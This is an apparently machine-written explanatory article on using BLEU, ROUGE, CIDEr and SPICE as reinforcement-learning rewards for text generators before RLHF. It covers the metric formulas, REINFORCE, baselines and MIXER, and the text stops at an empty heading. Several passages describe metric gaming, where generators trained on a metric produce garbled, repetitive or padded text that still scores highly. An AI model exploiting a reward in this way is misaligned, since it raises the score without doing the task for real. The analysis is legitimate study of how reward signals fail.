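# Training text generators on BLEU, ROUGE and other automatic scores before RLHF

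## Text generators, reference texts and rewards

Text generators are programs that write text in response to an input, such as a sentence to translate, an article to summarize, a photograph to describe or a remark to answer. From about 2015 to 2020, researchers trained many of them by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, and used a formula to score their success. These formulas, such as BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries and CIDEr for image captions, already existed as ways to compare finished systems. Each measures how much a machine's text overlaps with texts that people wrote for the same input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a common step in building chat assistants, uses the same set-up but replaces the formula with a neural network that imitates human preferences.

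### Predicting the next word

Nearly all of these generators write from left to right, one word at a time. Given the input and the words so far, a neural network computes a number for every word in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the words so far are "So long and thanks for" and the network has a toy vocabulary of four words. It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

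The usual way to train such a network is cross-entropy training, also called maximum likelihood training. The training program takes a text that a person wrote and, at each position, looks up the probability that the network gave to the word the person actually used. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the person wrote "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if the person wrote "that", it is about 2.53. For a whole text of words w₁ to wₙ, the loss is the sum over all positions t:

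L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Gradient descent then lowers the loss. For each network parameter, the program computes whether a small increase or decrease would reduce L and moves the parameter slightly in that direction.

During this training, the preceding words always come from the human text. After computing the loss for the fifth word, for example, the program ignores the network's prediction and supplies the person's fifth word as context for the sixth. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast and stable, but the network never has to continue a sentence it began itself.

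### Turning probabilities into text

A trained network supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure, decoding, picks the words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step, which does not always produce the most probable sentence. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.5 and another 0.4, but the best continuation has probability 0.4 after the first and 0.9 after the second. Greedy decoding produces a sentence of probability 0.20 and misses one of probability 0.36.

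Beam search reduces such search errors. At every step, it extends each of the k best partial sentences and keeps the k best results, so computing time grows in proportion to k. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which set off much of the work on metric rewards, put the typical gain at one or two BLEU points on a scale of 100.

Sampling draws the next word at random according to its probability, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100. A setting called temperature divides the network's raw numbers before softmax, which makes improbable words more or less likely to be drawn. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, close to greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding from large language models tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while plain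 sampling produces some odd words because the many improbable words together have a good deal of probability. Beam search works well for translation, where the output is tightly constrained.

The second use of sampling, which matters more for reinforcement learning, is to produce the texts that a program learns from by trial and error. Only sampled texts can earn a reward, so a good sentence that the network almost never samples will almost never be rewarded.

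### Many correct texts for one input

Cross-entropy training treats one human text as the right answer at every position, though most inputs have many right answers. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives three human translations of a single Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the party. One begins "It is a guide to action", another "It is the guiding principle", and the last "It is the practical guide for the army".

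Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count the ways a sentence can be translated. For 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, annotators typed in alternative English wordings for each phrase, then for combinations of phrases, until they had a compact network of whole translations. With all annotators' networks pooled, the median Arabic sentence had 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence 26 billion. Not all of these were good English, but when three readers judged 1,836 of them, at least one reader accepted 90 percent as grammatical.

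Even these sets were incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with other people's independent translations. Turning such a translation into the nearest member of the set took edits amounting to 19 percent of its length for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese. About half of the edits were for small differences, such as an optional "the" or a variant spelling.

### References and automatic metrics

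A reference is a human-written text used as a correct answer in an evaluation. An automatic metric is a formula or program that scores a generated text, usually by comparing it with one or more references. Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because human evaluations could take weeks or months and developers wanted to check the effect of each day's changes. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness mainly by counting shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and gives a score between 0 and 1 that many papers multiply by 100.

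Good human translations score far below 1 because a few references cover only a tiny share of the billions of possible translations. On a test set of about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) found the same with image descriptions in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. Their dataset pairs each photograph with five human captions. They collected one more human caption for every test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. These extra captions scored 0.217 on the usual version of BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four words, and 0.471 on a subset of images with forty references each. A low score can therefore mean that a text is bad or only that its wording differs from the references.

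Papineni and colleagues knew this, but argued that BLEU only has to agree with human judgment on average over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording cancel out between systems. Reinforcement learning loses much of that protection because it typically scores and reinforces texts one at a time. Chen and colleagues warned that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences, and used the word "gaming" for cases where a metric gives a high score to a sentence that people judge to be poor.

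A metric of this kind also poses a technical problem, because ordinary gradient descent cannot use it. BLEU is calculated from the output words, so the network's probabilities affect the score only when they change those words. If training raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.45, greedy decoding still produces "all" and the score stays the same. If "the" overtakes "all", the output switches and the score jumps. Between jumps the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move. A program cannot try every text either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible texts of ten words. Policy gradient methods instead use the average score over sampled texts, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

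### One caption from input to score

In reinforcement learning, as Li (2018) describes it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent interacts with an environment and learns by trial and error how to make a sequence of decisions. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For text, the policy is the generator, an action is the choice of the next word, and the state is the input together with the words so far. An episode is the writing of one text from start to finish. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, here the metric's score for the finished text.

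One COCO photograph has the human-written caption "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." In the captioning experiment of Ranzato and colleagues, an image-recognition network first reduces each photograph to 1,024 numbers, which the generator takes in place of a first word. The generator then computes a probability for each of the 10,012 words in its vocabulary. The training program samples a word, adds it to the state, and repeats, with no reward until the caption ends or reaches 15 words.

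Suppose the finished caption is "a bus parked next to a tall building", and the reward is the share of its words that also occur in the reference. Seven of the eight words do, so the reward is 0.875; only "parked" is missing. BLEU is more elaborate and also counts longer runs of words. Of the seven pairs of neighbouring words in this caption, the reference contains "next to", "to a" and "tall building". With either formula, the program receives one number for the whole caption at the end of the episode, with no indication of which words lowered the score. It then makes the sampled words more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse.

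The simple formula compares a caption's words with the reference's and doesn't use the photograph, so it can score a wrong caption above an accurate one. "A coach waiting beside a skyscraper" might describe the same photograph accurately, but it scores 0.33 because it shares only the two occurrences of "a" with the reference. "A large bus sitting next to a very tall giraffe" scores 0.9.

The goal of training is to maximize the expected reward, meaning the average of the scores of all texts that the policy could write, each weighted by its probability:

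J = Σ p(text) × r(text)

The environment in text generation is almost trivial compared with that of a game or a robot's task. In the formal description given in *Selective Token Generation for Few-shot Natural Language Generation* (2022), the chosen word determines the next state, and when a metric scores whole texts, the reward is zero at every step except the last. Training is difficult because there are so many possible texts and each score gives so little information about them.

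### The two motives of 2015

Ranzato and colleagues gave two reasons for training this way. One was that a network trained with cross-entropy continues only human text during training, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake puts it in a situation unlike anything in training, which can lead to more mistakes. They called this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Researchers later disagreed about how much harm it does.

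The other reason was that training and testing used different measures. Cross-entropy measures how well a network predicts each word, but researchers judged their systems by BLEU or ROUGE on complete texts. Reinforcement learning offered a way to remove both mismatches, since the network trains on texts it samples itself and the reward can be any score, including the one used in the final test. The two arguments are separable, because a method can train a network on its own outputs and keep the word-by-word loss, as some methods of the time did. The argument from mismatched measures also assumes that a higher BLEU or ROUGE score still means a better text after the network has been trained to raise that score.

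### Metric tuning in statistical translation

Translation researchers were optimizing their systems for test metrics long before neural networks became dominant. A statistical translation system of the 2000s combined separately built components, such as a table of phrase translations, a model of fluent English and a penalty on length. Each component scored a candidate translation, and the system chose the candidate with the highest weighted sum of scores. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed setting the weights so that the system's output scored as well as possible on the evaluation metric itself. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, called this general kind of tuning a fundamental part of virtually all modern systems.

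The method searches along straight lines instead of using gradients. It starts with a set of perhaps a thousand sentences with references, and a list of the system's best candidate translations for each. As the weights move along a line, each candidate's weighted total changes linearly, so the program can calculate exactly where one candidate overtakes another. The metric can change only at those points, so the program checks its score on each stretch between them, keeps the best stretch, and moves on to another line. This is practical for a handful of weights. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned systems with 14 and 16 weights in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. In the captioning network of 2015, the layer connecting 512 hidden units to 10,012 words alone has about five million weights.

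Cer and colleagues also warned that a training algorithm might systematically exploit some metrics, producing poor translations with high scores. BLEU without its penalty for short output, for instance, would probably favour absurdly short translations. They tuned the same systems to different metrics and scored each result on all of them. For Chinese, tuning to METEOR, a metric that also recognizes synonyms and word stems, gave the best METEOR score of any system (44.68) but the worst Translation Edit Rate, which counts the corrections needed to reach a reference (84.74, where lower is better).

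In a 2010 study, human judges tended to prefer systems tuned to BLEU, or to its close relative NIST, over systems tuned to edit-based metrics. Yet Translation Edit Rate, an edit-based metric, agreed well with human judgments when researchers used it only for evaluation. How well a metric evaluated systems was already a poor guide to how well it would work as a training target.

### Chronology

The main steps from metric tuning to learned rewards were these:

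- 2003: Och publishes minimum error rate training.
- 2015: Ranzato and colleagues release MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which trains neural networks for summarization, translation and captioning on ROUGE and BLEU.
- 2016: Shen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues train neural translation systems on metric scores, and Li and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to dialogue.
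- 2017: Rennie and colleagues work on image captions, Pasunuru and Bansal on video captions, and Paulus and colleagues on summaries. Bahdanau and colleagues add a second network that estimates rewards for unfinished texts. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber train translation systems on simulated human ratings, and Christiano and colleagues introduce RLHF for games and simulated robots.
- 2018: Edunov and colleagues compare the training objectives then in use. Leike and colleagues propose reward models, neural networks that learn from human judgments how to score behaviour, as a general research programme.
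- 2019 and 2020: Choshen and colleagues question what reinforcement learning contributes to translation. Böhm and colleagues, and then Stiennon and colleagues, train summarizers on learned rewards.

At the end of this period, in September 2020, *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* still called it unclear whether reinforcement learning benefited text generation. Later work took little from the earlier experiments. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, cites none of the literature on reinforcement learning for text generation.

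## How BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE score a text

All four metrics compare a generated text with references, but they count different things. BLEU measures how much of the generated text also occurs in the references, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the references occurs in the generated text. CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight than common ones, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the sentences mention. Three made-up sentences show the differences:

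- Reference: "The minister resigned after the vote on the budget."
- Paraphrase: "Following the budget vote, the minister stepped down."
- Garbled text: "The vote resigned after the minister on the budget."

### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat. The string "the the the the the" contains only a word from the reference, so its precision would be 1. BLEU therefore clips the counts: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. The reference has three occurrences of "the", so the string scores 3/5. For runs of n words,

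pₙ = clipped matches of length n / all n-grams of length n in the generated text

The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of p₁ to p₄, which is the fourth root of their product. Matches on single words show whether the text has the right vocabulary, and matches on longer runs show whether the words are in a plausible order. Because the four numbers are multiplied, one low value lowers the whole score, and a single zero makes it zero.

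Precision alone would favour very short texts. The two words "the budget" have perfect precision against the reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length c of the generated text and the length r of the reference (the closest in length, if there are several):

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For "the budget", c is 2 and r is 9, so the penalty multiplies the score by 0.03.

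BLEU gives every n-gram of a given length the same weight, so matching "the" adds as much to the score as matching "resigned". A synonym of a reference word gets no credit. BLEU matches runs of up to four words and does not measure how those runs fit together.

### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE*, offered a set of metrics for summaries, because even a simple human evaluation at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a regular contest for summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE-N is a recall score:

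ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the references

ROUGE-N measures recall, which extra words never reduce, so a system could raise its score by writing more. This mattered little at DUC because each task set a target length, such as 100 words.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference, and precision P is its length divided by the length of the generated text. An F-score combines them:

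F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

With β = 1, recall and precision count equally, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The DUC evaluations set β so high that only recall counted.

Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", which contains both halves of the reference in the wrong order. The longest common subsequence can include only one of those halves.

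Lin's ROUGE-L scores a summary of several sentences by comparing each reference sentence with every summary sentence and merging the matches. Reordering the summary's sentences therefore doesn't change the score.

### A garbled text that beats a paraphrase

BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. In the paraphrase about the minister, five of the eight words and two of the seven pairs ("the budget" and "the minister") match the reference. The paraphrase is one word shorter than the reference, so its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. Its BLEU-2 score is 0.88 × √(5/8 × 2/7) = 0.37.

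All nine words in the garbled text match the reference, as do six of its eight word pairs. There is no brevity penalty, so BLEU-2 is √(1 × 6/8) = 0.87. For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is seven words for the garbled text, "the resigned after the on the budget", but only three for the paraphrase, "the vote the".

| Text | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
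| Paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Garbled text | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The garbled text scores higher than the paraphrase on every metric, although it describes a vote resigning. Swapping two nouns destroys the meaning but breaks only two pairs of adjacent words. Adding references that contain "stepped down" or "following" could raise the paraphrase's BLEU score, but it would not lower the garbled text's score, since its matches would still count.

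### METEOR and CIDEr

METEOR partly solves the synonym problem. It pairs up the words of the two texts, accepting exact matches, shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, and combines precision and recall into one score. It then applies a penalty that grows as the matched words fall into more separate chunks, so scrambled text scores lower.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption matches what most people write about an image. Their metric weights each n-gram by its frequency in the sentence and its rarity in the dataset:

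weight = share of the sentence's n-grams × log(all images / images whose references contain the n-gram)

In a dataset of 1,000 images, a common phrase such as "standing on" might occur in the references for 500 images, which gives it a rarity factor of ln 2, or 0.69. A rarer phrase such as "bald eagle" might occur for only 10 images, which gives it a factor of ln 100, or 4.6, and therefore more weight in the score.

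The weights for one sentence form a vector, g, with one entry for each possible n-gram. CIDEr compares the vectors of the caption c and a reference s by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = g(c) · g(s) / (‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(s)‖)

The result is 1 if the two sentences have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share no n-grams with nonzero weight. CIDEr averages this result over all references, then over the four n-gram lengths, from one to four words.

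Cosine similarity depends on proportions, so writing every word of a caption twice leaves the single-word part of the score unchanged. Vedantam and colleagues found that long sentences that repeated high-confidence words sometimes scored higher. They expected developers to optimize for the metric and published a hardened version, CIDEr-D, with three defences. It does not reduce words to their stems, as CIDEr does, so a caption needs the correct word forms. It multiplies the score by a length term,

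e^(−(difference in length)² / (2 × 6²))

which is 0.61 for a caption six words longer or shorter than the reference and 0.14 for a difference of twelve. And because a system could still fill a caption to the right length with repeated phrases, CIDEr-D clips the counts as BLEU does. A further factor of 10 only changes the scale. The two versions ranked captions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

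CIDEr-D still does not test grammar. Articles and prepositions have little weight as single words because they appear in the captions of nearly every image, so they affect the score mainly as parts of longer phrases.

### SPICE

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) scores captions without n-grams. The paper gives the example of two COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". They describe very different images, but n-gram metrics rate them as similar because both contain the five-word phrase "standing on top of a".

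SPICE first runs a grammatical parser on each sentence and turns the result into a scene graph, a network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It then breaks the graph into small statements, called tuples. The caption about the girl yields statements such as "there is a girl", "the girl is young" and "the girl is on top of the court". With the references' graphs merged into one, the score is

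SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the caption's tuples that match the references, and R is the share of the references' tuples that match the caption. Synonyms count as matches, but a tuple with one wrong element earns nothing. The giraffe caption has no object in common with the other one, so it scores zero against it.

The SPICE score depends on the parser. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) gives an example in which the parser misreads a caption, which can make the score wrong. SPICE also does not measure fluency, which is a larger gap. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that a system could game it with captions that list objects, attributes and relations but neglect grammar. Repetition does not lower the score either, because a second "on a street" adds no new tuple and leaves P and R unchanged.

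### BLEU as a reward for one sentence

Over a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matching word runs and the total word runs from all sentences before dividing, and it applies the brevity penalty to the total length. A sentence with no matching four-word run therefore doesn't bring the score to zero, because other sentences contain some. A long translation can also offset a short one when the penalty is calculated.

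A training program that scores one sentence at a time loses this pooling. Under BLEU-4, the paraphrase about the minister scores exactly zero because it has no matching run of three words, and the garbled text scores zero because it has no matching run of four. A policy trained on these rewards would not learn which text was closer to the reference. Scoring a whole batch together avoids the zeros but gives every text the same reward, which Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, calls a weak, averaged signal.

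One remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. Filipek's software can set a floor under the counts, add a constant to them, or use values that shrink exponentially. If the program adds 1 to the matches and totals for all runs of two or more words, BLEU-4 becomes 0.24 for the paraphrase and 0.45 for the garbled text, so the worse sentence now gets the higher reward.

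For Google's translation system, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, replaced BLEU in training with a score they called GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four words within a sentence and takes the lower of precision and recall:

GLEU = min(matches / n-grams in the output, matches / n-grams in the reference)

The paraphrase has 26 n-grams and the reference has 30. Seven match, so the paraphrase's GLEU is 7/30, or 0.23. The garbled text also has 30 n-grams, 17 of which match, so it scores 0.57. Because GLEU pools n-grams of all lengths, a text can score above zero without matching any four-word sequence. Taking the minimum of precision and recall penalizes both padding and omission. Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU over whole test sets, which makes it a good substitute for BLEU, but it also fails to measure meaning.

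### Agreement with human judgment

Researchers usually validate a metric by measuring its correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

For translation, Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. The correlation was 0.99 for raters who knew only English and 0.96 for bilingual raters. But five sets that differ so widely in quality are an easy test, and later comparisons were less favourable to BLEU. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics every year on the output of current systems. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) found that metrics built on neural networks agreed better with human ratings, so they put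 "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle.

Lin tested ROUGE against human judgments of summaries from three years of DUC. For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both had a correlation of 0.99 with the human judgments on the 2002 data, but only 0.84 and 0.83 on the 2001 data with one reference. For 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.49 in 2001 and 0.50 in 2003, again with one reference. Removing common words such as "the" before counting raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86 on the 2001 data, which suggests that matches on these words had added noise.

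The judges in these studies rated content coverage, or how much of a single human summary's content appeared in the machine's summary. Like ROUGE, they were comparing the machine's summary with a reference. A correlation of 0.99 with their ratings is good evidence that ROUGE tracks content, but no evidence that it tracks readability or factual accuracy.

Anderson and colleagues had richer ratings for captions. In the 2015 COCO contest, people answered five questions about the output of 15 systems and about human captions. Three of the questions give these correlations across the 16 entries:

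| Metric | As good as a human caption, or better | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

BLEU-4 had almost no correlation with overall quality here, and systems that scored higher on it tended to write less detailed captions. With 16 entries, a single one can shift a correlation considerably, and the human captions probably did, because people rated them highly while n-gram metrics scored them below the best systems. The metrics correlated much better with correctness alone.

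All these figures describe averages over many texts. Vedantam and colleagues tested how well metrics choose between individual texts, which is closer to what reinforcement learning needs. They showed people a human-written caption and asked which of two other captions was more similar to it, then checked whether each metric made the same choice. With 48 references per image, every metric agreed with people at least 97 percent of the time when both captions were written by humans but one described a different photograph. When both captions were machine-written and described the same photograph, BLEU-4 agreed with people in 63.6 percent of cases, METEOR in 67.7 percent and CIDEr in 72.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training sets usually have far fewer than 48 references. People were also asked to judge similarity, which Vedantam and colleagues distinguished from quality,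 noting that people often prefer a caption that is not the most typical one.

### Why correlation is not enough for a training target

Correlation studies use texts produced by existing systems. Most of those systems learned from human text, so their output is usually fairly fluent, and a metric can do well in these studies without measuring fluency. Anderson and colleagues stated that SPICE, like the n-gram metrics, relies on the assumption that captions are well formed.

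A metric can correlate well with human judgments and still be a poor training target. Suppose a study includes 999 fluent, correctly ranked texts and one garbled text with the top score. The correlation is still close to 1, but a program that picks the highest-scoring text will pick the garbled one. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, but over many more texts. Whenever a sampled text scores higher than it should, training makes similar texts more probable, so a flaw that was too rare to affect the correlation can become common. The generator then writes texts unlike those in the study, and the measured correlation no longer applies to them.

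Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, turned this problem into two tests for a captioning metric:

- Captions that people consider good should get high scores.
- Captions that get high scores should be good in people's judgment.

BLEU and ROUGE fail the requirement that good texts score high, because they give the paraphrase about the minister a low score. They also give the garbled text a high score, which fails the requirement that high-scoring texts be good.

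N-gram metrics can score worse captions above better ones even when no model has been trained to maximize those metrics. The extra human captions that Chen and colleagues collected scored 0.854 on CIDEr-D against five references. A captioning network that Liu and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored 0.947 on the same test set, and also beat the human captions on BLEU-4. But when Liu and colleagues asked people to rate captions, they rated 87 percent of a sample of human captions at least "okay", compared with 38 percent of the network's.

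SPICE gives good captions high scores, and it ranked human captions above the systems in the COCO contest. But it can also give bad captions high scores. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on SPICE alone, the captions became long and repetitive. They proposed SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight, so that CIDEr's n-gram matching would discourage ungrammatical text. They argued that SPIDEr must give good captions high scores because both SPICE and CIDEr do, but the low CIDEr-D scores of human captions cast doubt on whether CIDEr does.

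Researchers can use a collection of human captions and ratings to check whether good captions score high on a metric, but to check whether high-scoring captions are good, they have to train a system on the metric and ask people to rate its captions. That second result holds only for that amount of training, because a longer or more effective search may find high-scoring bad captions that the earlier one missed.

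## How a score becomes a training signal

A metric gives one number for a finished text, and the training program must use that number to adjust millions of network parameters. Most work on metric rewards used REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples texts from the network and makes each one more or less probable according to its reward.

### The REINFORCE gradient

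The expected reward defined earlier is J = Σ p(y) r(y), where y stands for a text. Only the probabilities depend on the network's parameters, since the metric gives a particular text the same score whatever the network does. The gradient, written ∇, is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

This formula does not need a slope for the metric, but sampling cannot estimate the sum directly because its terms are not weighted by p(y). A rule of calculus supplies the missing weight. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so

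∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y)

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

where E means the average over texts sampled from the policy. The program can now sample one text, multiply its score by the gradient of its log-probability, and use the result as an estimate of ∇J. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average.

Cross-entropy training raises the log-probability of human-written text, while REINFORCE raises the log-probability of text sampled from the policy, in proportion to its reward. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) describes REINFORCE as treating the samples as correct answers and reweighting them by their rewards.

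### Baselines

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr are never negative, so plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every sampled text that scores above zero, including poor ones. Higher-scoring texts get a larger increase, but it can take many samples for the difference to show.

Suppose a policy can write only two texts, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3. Softmax turns the policy's raw number for each text into a probability. A small increase in A's raw number raises log p(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log p(B) at the same rate. Sampling A therefore gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the slope of the expected score, and sampling B gives 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. The average of the two, 0.05, is the true slope, but the estimate from B, which is drawn half the time, has the wrong sign.

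A baseline b, subtracted from the reward, reduces this noise:

∇J = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)]

With b = 0.4, sampling A gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and sampling B gives −0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. Either sample now gives the exact answer. With a real policy, a good baseline removes much of the noise, but not all of it.

The baseline does not change the average because the term it adds is zero:

E[b ∇log p(y)] = b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0

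The probabilities of all texts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof takes the baseline b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b does not depend on the sampled text. It may depend on the input or on the network's parameters. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to a single word and show that anything fixed before the policy chooses the word contributes nothing on average. A baseline can therefore differ from word to word, as long as it depends only on the words before it.

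### One update in numbers

Suppose a sampled text scores 0.5 and the baseline is 0.4. The difference, called the advantage, is 0.1. At each position in the text, REINFORCE changes the raw numbers that go into softmax in proportion to

(r − b) × (1 − p) for the sampled word

−(r − b) × p for every other word

where p is the word's current probability. Take the four-word vocabulary from the textbook example, and suppose the policy sampled "the". Its raw number rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.067, while that of "all" falls by 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. The table gives the new probabilities, along with those that would result if the text had scored only 0.3.

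| Word | Before | After a score of 0.5 | After a score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.440 | 0.421 | 0.459 |
| the (sampled) | 0.330 | 0.352 | 0.308 |
| your | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.152 |
| that | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.081 |

The example changes the raw numbers directly, with a step size of 1, whereas real training changes the parameters that produce them, in much smaller steps.

REINFORCE applies the same advantage to every word of the text. The earlier bus caption scored 0.875, and "parked" was its only word not in the reference. With a baseline of 0.8, REINFORCE would make "parked" more likely, along with all the other words. The program needs many samples to learn that captions with "parked" score slightly lower than captions without it.

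### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. An untrained network spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary of about 10,000 words, and a random string of words almost never shares a pair of neighbouring words with the reference. Nearly all samples therefore get about the same reward, which leaves nothing to reinforce. By contrast, a network trained with cross-entropy on one of their datasets was effectively choosing among roughly 50 words at each position.

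Their method, MIXER, therefore starts from a network trained on human text and hands over to REINFORCE gradually:

1. The program trains the network with cross-entropy alone, for 20 passes through the data in summarization and captioning and 25 in translation.
2. For the next five passes, it keeps cross-entropy for all but the last two words of each text (three in translation). The network samples those last words itself, the metric scores the result, and REINFORCE trains the sampled words.
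3. The program moves the switch two or three words earlier and trains for another five passes.
4. It repeats this until the network samples the whole text and REINFORCE trains every word.

In a 15-word caption, for example, the part trained with cross-entropy shrinks from 15 words to 13, then 11, then 9. The baseline comes from a small linear model that predicts the final reward from the network's internal state at each position. Ranzato and colleagues trained this model to minimize its squared error, but didn't use that error to update the main network, to avoid a feedback loop.

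They tested MIXER on three tasks: writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translating TED talk subtitles from German into English, and captioning COCO photographs. The table gives the scores with greedy decoding. It includes Data as Demonstrator, a method that sometimes feeds the network its own predictions during training but still uses the next word of the human text as the target.

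| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER, which uses the metric as a reward, scored highest on all three tasks but was clearly ahead only in summarization. In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without using BLEU as a reward.

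Ranzato and colleagues also scored their summarizers on a metric that they had not been trained on:

| Training of the summarizer | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 as reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU as reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

When Ranzato and colleagues trained a headline generator on ROUGE, its ROUGE score rose but its BLEU score fell by more than a quarter, while training on BLEU raised both scores. They took this as evidence that a system should be trained on the metric that will be used to test it. But the fall in BLEU also casts doubt on whether training on ROUGE improved the headlines, since better headlines should have raised both scores. The headlines may have become longer, because ROUGE-2 recall never penalizes extra words and BLEU's precision does, but Ranzato and colleagues did not report the lengths.

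The evaluation relied on metrics, with a few sample headlines for illustration. One article began by reporting that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's headline was "greece does not take radical measures to [unknown word] deficit", which states the condition as fact.

Later experiments suggest that starting with cross-entropy training mattered more than the gradual schedule. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, used the same translation data and applied REINFORCE to whole sentences straight after cross-entropy training. They reached 20.92 BLEU, slightly above MIXER, although their network started from a higher score (19.33 against 17.74). Rennie and colleagues found that the schedule brought little or no benefit on COCO. Liu and colleagues found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule and other settings,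 and tried ten combinations to get their best result.

### Actor-critic training

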